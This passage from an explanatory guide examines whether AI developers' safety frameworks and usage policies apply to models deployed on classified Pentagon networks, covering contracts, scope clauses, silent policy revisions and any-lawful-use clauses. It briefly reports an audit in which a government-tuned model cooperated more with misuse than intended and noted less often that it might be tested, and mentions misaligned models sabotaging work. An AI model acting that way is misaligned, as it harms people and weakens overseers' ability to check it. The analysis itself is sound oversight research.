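# AI Safety Commitments and Classified Government Work: Finding Out Which Promises Apply and Whether Anyone Can Check Them

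## What AI companies promise and how classified work changes it

AI safety commitments are promises that AI developers publish about how they will test their models, limit the risks from them and restrict what customers do with them. Several of the largest American developers also supply models to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, called the Department of War in government documents since late 2025), including for use on classified networks. Very few people can read the full contracts, and outsiders cannot watch the models at work. To find out whether a promise holds in a given military deployment, a reader has to piece together several documents that different people wrote for different purposes and that are not always consistent.

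### Four texts, one deployment

A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

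Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" narrowly, to mean the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy is based largely on what a model can do, such as whether it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, or whether a model with wide access to sensitive systems could carry out sabotage. For other concerns, Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on social impacts.

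A company's published usage policy sets out what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans designing weapons, running targeting software and tracking people without their consent, among other things, and the company enforces it by monitoring use and suspending accounts. Companies sometimes also name a few red lines, which are uses they say they will not allow for any customer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

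The contract is the agreement the company and the agency signed, plus any later amendments. It can tighten, loosen or replace the usage policy. Anthropic states in its usage policy that it may agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. The loosest arrangement is an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the usage policy prohibits.

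Contracts are also the hardest of these texts to get. OpenAI chose and published a few paragraphs of its agreement. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's deals with four developers, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The government had heavily redacted many of those documents before releasing them.

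The law also sets limits, through the Constitution, statutes and executive orders, and below them the Pentagon's own directives. A contract cannot authorise an agency to break the law, but it can forbid things the law allows. What a law means is often disputed, and an agency will usually act on its own lawyers' reading until a court or Congress corrects it.

A simple case shows how much these texts can differ. Suppose a Pentagon analyst wants a model to use a database of phone locations bought from a data broker to reconstruct where one American went over the past year.

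The safety framework does not apply to the request because tracking one person is not a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's usage policy does forbid it, because the ban on tracking people without consent also covers "analysis of previously collected data".

The law is less clear on whether the government can buy phone location records without a warrant. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain such records. Government lawyers read that ruling as covering records the government compels a company to hand over, but not records it buys, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026). That advocacy paper urges Congress to ban such purchases and names the Defense Department among the reported buyers. Senator Tom Cotton argued the other side at a hearing in March 2026, saying that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should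 be able to as well. At the same hearing, FBI director Kash Patel confirmed that the bureau buys commercially available information, according to FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on 'data broker loophole'* (2026), though a spokesperson later denied that Patel had said this included Americans' location data. A bill to require a warrant was before Congress at the time.

So the answer depends on the contract. If the contract allows any lawful use and adds no other limits, the analyst may go ahead once the agency's lawyers approve. The wording that OpenAI announced on March 2, 2026 on its face rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, even with purchased data, so under that contract the analyst may not go ahead. Someone who read only the usage policy would be right under one of these contracts and wrong under the other, and couldn't tell which one applied.

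### Three questions that need different evidence

People who argue about these commitments tend to conflate three questions: whether the commitment applies to a given deployment, whether the company has disclosed an exception to it, and whether the company and its customer are keeping it.

Finding out whether a commitment applies requires reading definitions, scope clauses and contract terms. A single definition can be enough to exclude a deployment from a promise that sounds universal.

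Companies choose which exceptions to disclose. Anthropic, for example, has a support page called *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*. As the page stood in December 2025, Anthropic might allow "carefully selected government entities" to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis. The bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and several other uses still applied, and the exception covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the lower tiers in the company's framework at the time. The page is helpful, but it does not prove that no other exceptions exist, because the paragraph in the usage policy that lets Anthropic agree special terms with governments does not require it to publish them.

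A document written beforehand cannot show whether anyone is keeping the commitment. When The Intercept asked OpenAI about the released contracts, a spokesperson replied that the company's restrictions "are also reflected in our signed agreement". If that is accurate, the restrictions apply, but the people using the system may still not observe them. The company itself may not know how its system was used. The Intercept also reports that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

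Confusing these questions can lead readers to judge a company too harshly or too generously. A developer that publishes an exception and stays within it has kept its word, even if critics dislike the exception. A developer has a weaker claim to have kept its word if a secret contract term overrides its usage policy, however admirable that policy is.

### Why outsiders cannot test a model on a classified network

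The US government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would damage national security. The three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, reflect increasing expected damage. A security clearance is the government's decision, normally after a background investigation, that a person may see information up to a certain level. The holder also needs a work-related reason to see any particular material. A classified network is a government computer network cleared for secret information and closed to people without clearance. Some are air-gapped, or physically or logically cut off from outside networks, including the AI developer's.

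The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level", a term that often appears in announcements about AI. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), IL5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified information, and IL7 is for top secret and similarly critical material. IL6 lies between them and holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). A news story about Pentagon AI may concern an unclassified system, so the grade is worth checking. GenAI.mil, the AI platform that the Pentagon opened to its whole workforce in December 2025, had more than 1.3 million users by May 2026, but it runs at IL5. Findings about it therefore do not automatically apply to the secret networks.

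Outsiders can fairly easily check whether a public chatbot refuses requests that its usage policy prohibits. A researcher opens an account, sends a few hundred such requests and counts how many the model declines. The researcher can publish the prompts, and anyone who doubts the result can run them again. On a classified network, a researcher without clearance cannot get an account. A government employee with an account could in principle run the same test, but could not publish any prompt or answer that contained classified information, and no outsider could repeat the work.

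Testing the public version is a poor substitute, because the government may be using a different model. Anthropic makes a set of models called Claude Gov only for government customers. It limits access to people who work in classified environments, and advertises that the models "refuse less" when they handle classified information. That may be sensible, since an intelligence analyst has little use for a model that refuses to work with secret documents, but it means the public Claude's refusal rate doesn't show how often Claude Gov refuses. Anthropic also states that the government models went through the same rigorous safety testing as all its others, but the statement gives no results and outsiders cannot check it.

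The model is only part of the system. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards in layers: some are trained into the model, some are added when developers build it into a product, such as filters that catch harmful outputs, and some monitor use afterwards. The filters, classifiers and monitoring that run around a model make up its safety stack. A company can configure this stack differently for each customer, so two deployments of the same model can behave quite differently.

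OpenAI says that it runs its own safety stack for the Pentagon from the cloud, with cleared engineers and safety researchers involved, and that this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If this works as described, it would be a stronger check than a written rule alone. But the verification would be independent only of the Pentagon, because OpenAI sold the system whose use it is checking.

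### From the 2025 awards to the classified networks

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI tools for national security work (CDAO, 2025). At the end of that year, only Anthropic of the four had models in classified use, through a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir. After Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up agreement without bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon reached follow-up agreements with the other three in early 2026, which moved them towards classified networks. OpenAI's agreement dates from February 27. On May 1 the Pentagon announced deals to put AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX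 (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports give seven because the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight were authorised to operate on the networks at that point. By September about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to Emil Michael, the official in charge of the change (quoted in Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

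### The checks, in order

1. **Identify the deployment.** Establish which model is in use, for which agency and on which network. Claude on the web, a chatbot on GenAI.mil and a government-only model at IL6 may come under different promises.

2. **Read the scope of the safety framework**, in the version in force on the date that matters. Anthropic brought five versions of its framework into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026; Anthropic logs the changes on its website and in the document itself. See also whether anyone has the job of comparing contracts with the framework. At Anthropic a designated officer reviews major ones.

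3. **Compare the usage policy with the contract**, and search for published exceptions. Exceptions go out of date too. The one for foreign intelligence depended on a system of safety levels, and Anthropic has since rebuilt its framework's main recommendations around arguments for safety instead.

4. **Confirm that the contract text is genuine, complete and current.** The Pentagon and OpenAI disowned two of the documents that The Intercept received, calling them drafts released by mistake. In OpenAI's February amendment the government blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight".

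5. **Look for evidence from the running system.** This means evidence of which model is answering, which safety stack surrounds it and who can read the logs.

6. **Find out whether an independent auditor has examined it**, that is, a person or body outside both the company and its customer. Ask what the auditor had access to, and who could cut the findings before publication.

7. **Find out what regulators, government testers and legislators can demand.** Some of them can see classified material that private auditors cannot.

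8. **Look at what happened when a commitment and a contract collided**: who gave way, what it cost them, and how the public came to hear of it.

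## Does the safety framework cover a model built for government?

Once a reader knows that a deployment uses, say, Claude Gov on a secret network, the next step is to find out whether the company's safety framework covers that model. Companies rarely answer this directly. The answer usually depends on a scope clause, the sentence or two defining which models the policy covers, and sometimes on one or two adverbs.

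Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good worked example because the company publishes dated versions of it and because more is publicly known about Claude Gov than about most government-only models. The version to read is 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and which Anthropic still listed as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

### Reading the scope clause

Anthropic's scope clause is in the part of its policy about Risk Reports. The company publishes a report every three to six months to assess how dangerous its models are, describe its protections and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Each report must cover all "publicly deployed" models as of a cut-off date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It must also cover an "internally deployed" model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated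 research, and that those risks significantly exceed the ones in an earlier report. (A misaligned model has goals its developer did not intend, which might lead it to sabotage its work.) Reports must always cover internal models that carry out large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic does not define "publicly deployed" or "internally deployed".

The clause limits only the Risk Reports. The policy also sets out plans that have no such limit, including one to maintain or improve Anthropic's current protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. A model could therefore fall outside the clause and still come under the rest of the policy, but Anthropic would not have to publish an analysis of it.

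Anthropic also decides for itself whether an internal model is risky enough to include in a report, and it considers only the risks from misalignment and automated research. A model that had become far more willing to help with chemical weapons would not have to be included for that reason. Anthropic may voluntarily include other models, but it states that doing so "does not expand the commitments".

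The safety framework clearly covers many government deployments. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, the Claude for Government application offers ordinary Claude models, typically shortly after their commercial release. The Risk Reports have to cover these models because private customers use them too. Whether the reports also have to cover Claude Gov is a harder question.

### Testing Claude Gov against the clause

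Claude Gov runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), every user needs at least a Secret clearance and has to work from an accredited network. The model is therefore not publicly deployed in the ordinary sense of the term.

One argument for including a government model is that "internally" and "publicly" may together cover every deployment. If "internally" means inside Anthropic, "publicly" could mean everywhere else, including any customer's network. Otherwise a model sold to a single customer would fall under neither term, and the clause would cover a consumer chatbot but miss some of the company's most sensitive deployments. The policy's purpose also favours this reading, because Anthropic warns in it that the danger of sabotage by misaligned models may eventually extend to systems "deployed within government".

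However, Anthropic could have written "externally" if it meant all models that leave the company. Its February report introduces an inventory of the models it serves "externally and internally". The policy's use of "publicly" suggests something narrower, although the drafters may not have chosen the word that carefully.

"Internally deployed" fits Claude Gov worse. Anthropic's internal models are the ones its own staff use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company used one such model, "Model 2", heavily for coding and data generation but had no plans to release it. The February inventory lists Claude Gov and internal models as separate categories. Even if "internally" just means "not publicly", Claude Gov would have to pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models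 to qualify, and the strongest version in February was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than the commercial Claude Opus 4.6.

Read literally, the clause probably excludes Claude Gov. But Anthropic's February report, published when version 3.0 of the policy was new, includes a short assessment of Claude Gov. An appendix places every model the report covers under version 3 of the policy, regardless of which version was in force when Anthropic first deployed the model. This is better evidence than the clause's wording that Anthropic thinks the policy applies to Claude Gov. It does not settle whether the company has to keep reporting on the model, because the inclusion may have been voluntary. To see whether the practice has changed, readers can check Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which has a section on the coverage of unreleased models and another on models other than the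 two it focuses on.

The gap would matter most if Anthropic gave the government a more capable model than any it sold commercially. Between Risk Reports, the company must publish a separate analysis when it "publicly" deploys a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. On the narrow reading, neither requirement would apply to a model that went only to the government.

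### "The same rigorous safety testing"

Anthropic launched Claude Gov on June 5, 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and said then that it had undergone the same testing as the company's other models. Readers can examine that claim using the February 2026 report, which contains the first alignment results Anthropic published for the Sonnet 4.5 version of Claude Gov.

Anthropic had fine-tuned that version (trained an existing model a little further) to make it refuse less in classified settings. The company calls its assessment lightweight, as it relied only on an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model probes the behaviour of another. The company used a somewhat simpler set-up than usual because of what it called infrastructure limitations, though it believed the difference was not important for a model of this ability.

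Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, including some that Anthropic had not meant to make it less likely to refuse. Its scores for deception and sabotage barely changed, and it remarked less often that it might be in a test. Anthropic concluded that it had no specific reason to worry about sabotage. It considered the extra cooperation with misuse not very relevant because this part of the report dealt only with sabotage.

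Anthropic justifies a lighter assessment by reasoning that a lightly fine-tuned variant has much the same capabilities as the original model, which has already been fully assessed. That seems right for the model's knowledge, but it is much less convincing for its refusals, because the fine-tuning changed those, and the audit showed that it changed them more than intended.

In the inventory at the end of the report, the alignment entry for versions of Claude Gov not based on Sonnet 4.5 is "unknown". Anthropic also writes there that "we do not currently monitor usage" of Claude Gov by customers.

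The 2025 statement may still be true. Anthropic made it about earlier models, before Sonnet 4.5 existed, and "safety testing" might mean tests for dangerous capabilities rather than alignment audits. But if it did include alignment audits, it is odd that the company listed the alignment of those other versions as unknown eight months later. The statement is best read as an assurance about the models of June 2025, and it provides little assurance about whichever version an agency is using now.

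### Who compares the contract with the framework

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, is responsible for "reviewing major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships) for consistency with this policy". The officer also makes judgment calls about what the policy means, so presumably decides whether Claude Gov is "publicly deployed".

The review only checks whether a contract is consistent with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which concerns catastrophic risk, so a contract could pass even if it allowed things the usage policy bans. Anthropic does not define "major". The policy also does not require the officer to hold a security clearance, which he or she would need to read a classified annex.

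Outsiders learn almost nothing about these reviews. Anthropic does not promise in the policy to publish them, list the contracts the officer has examined or announce an objection. Some information could still come out if staff report suspected breaches, which they can do anonymously. The company has to investigate these reports and give its board quarterly updates. If it substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check might establish that a contract review took place, but it would not assess whether the officer reached the right conclusion.

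Independent experts sometimes review the Risk Reports too, but they may review only part of a report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers one section of the August report.

Anthropic has disclosed some lapses before. In October 2024 it published a short list of ways it had fallen short of the policy's first version. For example, it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These failings were minor, and none concerned a contract.

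A journalist or legislator can still ask whether the officer reviewed this contract, when, and against which version of the policy. They can also ask whether the review included any classified annexes and later amendments. A company could answer all of these questions without revealing any of the contract's terms, so a refusal would also be informative.

### Which version was in force

The version matters because companies rewrite their frameworks, sometimes heavily. A reader can look up the versions in effect on the dates of the contract and each amendment, and read each one in full, preferably in a copy archived at the time.

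Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on May 14, 2025, and was in force when the company announced Claude Gov in June and when the Pentagon made its award on July 14. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The promise in force at the time of the award was therefore stronger than the one in force today.

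In version 2.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic required "a combination of access controls and monitoring" when it deployed a model that needed the stronger safeguards to sufficiently trusted users. The changelog entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 mention no change to that rule. Clearances and closed networks controlled access to Claude Gov, but by February 2026 Anthropic was not monitoring how people used it. Whether this broke the older rule depends on whether the model needed the stronger safeguards and whether monitoring by the government would have counted. Version 3.4 records the rule only in its changelog, so someone who read just the current commitments could miss it.

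Changelogs leave out changes, so they are not a safe substitute for comparing the texts. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much they omit. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven developers had revised their frameworks under a new version label, and Zhu traced 710 individual commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven.

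Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The account could state the change, name only the general class of commitment, or leave the change out.

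Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of some kind, and they contained 392 material changes. The companies' accounts left out 118 of these altogether and partly announced another 134. That gives two rates:

- **Lenient:** 118 ÷ 392 = 30% of material changes were silent.
- **Strict:** (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64% were silent, if a partial announcement does not count.

The other four pairs belonged to xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so Zhu left them out of both rates. Across all twelve pairs, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict measure, companies did not mention 70% of these changes, or 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

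These figures are approximate. Claude models did much of the coding, Zhu was the only person who coded the changes by hand, and coders often disagreed about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change. Grouping the changes by section of the document lowers the strict rate from 64% to 49%. Zhu makes no claim about motive. An employee writing a changelog may describe a policy's new features and not think about a clause that disappeared. Whatever the motive, the omission has the same effect on someone trying to establish what a company had promised on a particular date.

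Some of the unannounced changes affect what the framework covers. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, Anthropic changed the comparison that determines whether a Risk Report must include an internal model. Its changelog and website entry didn't mention this change, and only the redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, showed it. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions but did not publish one for its biggest, from 2.2 to 3.0. Its account of that revision left out 27 of the 86 material changes and only partly announced another 31.

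A version number is not always enough to identify a framework's text either. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a framework file without giving it a new version label. Most of the edits were trivial, but one that Meta made in March 2025 narrowed its whole framework so that it no longer applied to models that only matched the most advanced ones. An auditor should therefore keep a copy of the file and its cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters the file.

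Companies may also split their promises between documents. Anthropic deals with legal requirements, including California's law on AI safety frameworks, in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions of that document, so readers cannot check its published list of changes.

### The other developers

The same questions apply to any framework. Does it cover government-only models, either by name or through broader wording? Does the company have to retest a model after fine-tuning it, and must it publish the results? For six other developers, the table lists the framework versions to read, along with relevant provisions and changes reported in Zhu.

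| Developer | Framework versions since early 2025 | What bears on a government-only model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2 (April 2025) | Models fine-tuned from one below the "High" risk threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. A promise to enable outside research and government access became a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025), 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.0 allowed deployment decisions to take account of how a model's risks compare with those of competitors' models. |
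| xAI | Draft (February 2025), then August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026 | The August 2025 version weakened a commitment to external testing of safeguards. In June 2026 a qualitative standard replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty for deployed systems. |
| Microsoft | February 2025, February 2026 | The company now discusses improvements to the framework at least every twelve months, where it used to do so every six. Its changelog fully announced 3 of 21 material changes. |
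| Meta | 1.1 (February 2025), 2 (April 2026) | Meta may now deploy a high-risk model "externally" if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Previously it ruled out external release. |
| Amazon | February 2025 | There is only one version, so there are no revisions to trace. |

Meta's wording comes closest to settling whether a framework covers government-only models. A model that Meta gives to an agency has left the company even if the public never sees it, so "externally" probably includes it. Anthropic did not use this word. Zhu's coding scheme has no category for government customers, so the study does not establish whether the other five frameworks name or imply them. A reader would have to search each text to find out.

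OpenAI's rule on fine-tuning matters for the Pentagon because fine-tuning is an obvious way to adapt a model for classified work. The rule depends on how dangerous the original model was. A government version would ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless the original was at or above the "High" threshold, where the exemption does not apply. The rule concerns safety measures, so readers would need to check separately when OpenAI has to repeat its tests. For the other five, it is unclear from the study whether fine-tuning triggers new tests.

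Readers also need to check the current text to see whether a company has to publish its results, because companies change disclosure commitments, among others, without clear notice. By Zhu's strict measure, the companies' accounts failed to identify 69% of the material changes to them.

The dates in the table help show which framework was in force when each deal was made. When the Pentagon announced its award to xAI in July 2025, the company had published only a draft framework. Google DeepMind's framework went from version 2.0 to 3.1 between Google's award that same month and the classified network deals of May 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework was in force for both its 2025 award and its February 2026 agreement, but in May 2026 the company added a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which is also worth checking. Two of the eight companies in the May 2026 announcement, Reflection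 and Oracle, are not among the twelve developers whose frameworks Zhu collected. If they have published nothing equivalent, there is no framework to apply to their own models.

### Company thresholds and military safety standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that even a safety framework that covers the model would be a weak substitute for the standards other military systems have to meet.

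Khlaaf and Myers West start with the idea of a risk threshold, the level of harm that a society is prepared to accept from a technology. Engineers developed formal risk analysis for nuclear systems during the Cold War, and safety-critical and defence systems still have to meet thresholds that grew out of that work. No comparable thresholds exist for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own instead, influenced by talk of an arms race and by speculative existential risks. They say this "safety revisionism" replaces established methods and terms with vaguer ones, and brings military AI into use sooner because less evidence of its safety is required. They want general-purpose models to meet the same kind of assurance requirements as other defence systems and to comply with the laws of war.

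The Pentagon and Anthropic use the word "catastrophic" very differently. Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, a hazard that could kill one person is catastrophic. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability, and a designated official has to accept whatever risk remains. Anthropic reserves the word for existential or global threats. A tool that occasionally mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one would present a catastrophic hazard under the Pentagon's standard but might not be covered by Anthropic's policy at all.

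The charge of vagueness also has some support. Google DeepMind used to define one threshold partly by AI progress running at about twice its 2020–2024 rate. Zhu found that in version 3.0 the company dropped the figure and referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

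The best reply is that the companies' frameworks were never meant to do this job. Anthropic states that its policy is not designed to be comprehensive. The military can analyse the hazards of a weapon system, but a developer usually can't, because it doesn't know what sensors will feed its model, who will act on the answers or how quickly. Traditional methods also depend on estimates of how often something will fail, which are hard to produce for a model used for thousands of different tasks. And a hazard analysis of one weapon would be unlikely to reveal that the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen, or might corrupt the training of its successor. On this view, the military needs both kinds of assessment.

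That defence of the frameworks is fair, but it means a model can satisfy every line of its developer's framework without anyone having shown that it is safe for a particular military task, which is what matters most in a government deployment. Showing that requires testing the whole system in the conditions where people will use it, and the Pentagon is the body that can run those tests. An official who hears that a targeting tool has passed its developer's safety testing should ask for the military's own hazard analysis and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk.

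## Comparing the usage policy with the contract

A usage policy limits a government customer only as far as the contract leaves it in place. A reader can check this by taking one rule from the policy, looking for a contract term on the same subject, and seeing which prevails if they conflict. Many contracts settle this in an order-of-precedence clause. The reader can then check whether the contract term forbids anything the law allows, what its qualifying words permit, who decides whether someone has broken it, and what the company can do about a breach.

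### Exceptions the company has disclosed

Anthropic first described its exceptions for governments in 2024, when it made two of its Claude 3 models available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon. It allowed selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence with Claude where the law authorised them to do so. Its examples were work against human traffickers, the detection of secret efforts at influence or sabotage, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy to work. All other restrictions stayed in place. Unlike the 2024 announcement, the later support page on exceptions lists domestic surveillance among the remaining bans, though this may only be a clarification.

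On that support page, as it stood in December 2025, Anthropic lists five things it considers before it adjusts the rules for an agency:

- how suitable its models are for the proposed uses
- the agency's legal authorities
- how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency and its use of AI are under

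Anthropic sets no threshold for any of these criteria and does not explain how it weighs them. The final test is whether the restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". An outsider could establish that an agency has an inspector general and answers to a congressional committee, but could not show that Anthropic had misapplied its own criteria. Anthropic also does not explain on the page what happens if an agency's oversight weakens after the deal, although in 2024 it committed to evaluating its partnerships regularly.

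The limit to models at AI Safety Level 2 fitted the Claude 3 models but is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic supplied later. Anthropic released the commercial Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 under the stricter protections of Level 3, and by February 2026 it had built its strongest version of Claude Gov on that model. Read literally, the support page did not allow that version to be used for foreign intelligence analysis, presumably one of the main uses an intelligence agency would have for it. Anthropic may have rated the government version separately, agreed to broader terms in a contract, or not updated the page. In any of these cases, the page is not a reliable guide to what an agency may do with Claude Gov.

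The usage policy, as Anthropic published it in late November 2026, has no such limit. Its paragraph on "certain governmental customers" covers any model and any restriction. The ordinary policy bans much of what armed forces do, including "battlefield management" and software for targeting or fire control, so an agency that uses Claude for those purposes needs a contract that departs from the policy. The support page described no exception of that kind.

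Companies also sometimes remove a rule for everybody, so there is no exception to disclose. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted the general ban on military uses from its usage policy but still forbade customers to use its services to develop weapons. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. As with safety frameworks, the comparison starts from the version in force when the parties signed.

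### The any-lawful-use clause

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also gave an under secretary 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. The passage as reproduced in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* names the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, but Defense One (2026) names the under secretary for research and engineering, so it would be sensible to send a records request to both offices.

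Defense One interprets such a clause to mean that a use of AI only has to meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a higher one specific to AI.

The government defends the clause by arguing that it should control how the military uses AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said during the dispute with Anthropic that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The government's case is also that elected officials and the law already constrain the military, and that a commander cannot rely on a tool that its supplier might withdraw over a disagreement. Critics reply that the law has not kept up with what AI can do. EFF (2026), the digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, argues that until Congress acts, any company can reasonably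 insist on its own guardrails, though it adds that nobody, including the companies, wants privacy to depend on them.

The 180 days ran out in July. By then OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", Google had reportedly accepted "all lawful use", and the Pentagon had announced its May deals with eight companies for "lawful operational use". These public examples do not prove that every Pentagon AI contract has the clause.

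In June the president extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their people depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum does not use the phrase "any lawful use". It provides for a classified annex within 90 days, so outsiders cannot read all of the policy.

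Civilian agencies nearly got an even stronger clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, circulated a draft in March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, and would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Vendors would not have had to retrain their models, so refusals trained into a model might have survived, but filters that enforced the usage policy would not have.

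The draft did not define a lawful government purpose, as Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* pointed out. The draft would also have overridden the policies of developers who had not signed the contract. The law firm Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to answer for its AI supplier's compliance with every provision, even though it bought access through a standard click-through agreement it could not negotiate.

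Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that GSA then dropped both the any-lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals in its June version. The government could now use a system for the purposes defined in the contract or order, and only with its commercially available features. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that an agency would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

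The final text took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing regulation that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule. Contracting officers can add it to existing contracts at their discretion, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). In describing the final changes, Will does not mention that the licence or the ban on refusals was restored. The government can suspend its use of a model at any time and run its own tests for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Vendors have seven days to report any material change that weakens a model's guardrails.

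The clause still prevails over any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A usage policy can therefore apply to a civilian agency only where it does not conflict with the clause. The individual order also matters because it defines what the agency may use the model for. A formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, has yet to take place.

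### What the terms forbid

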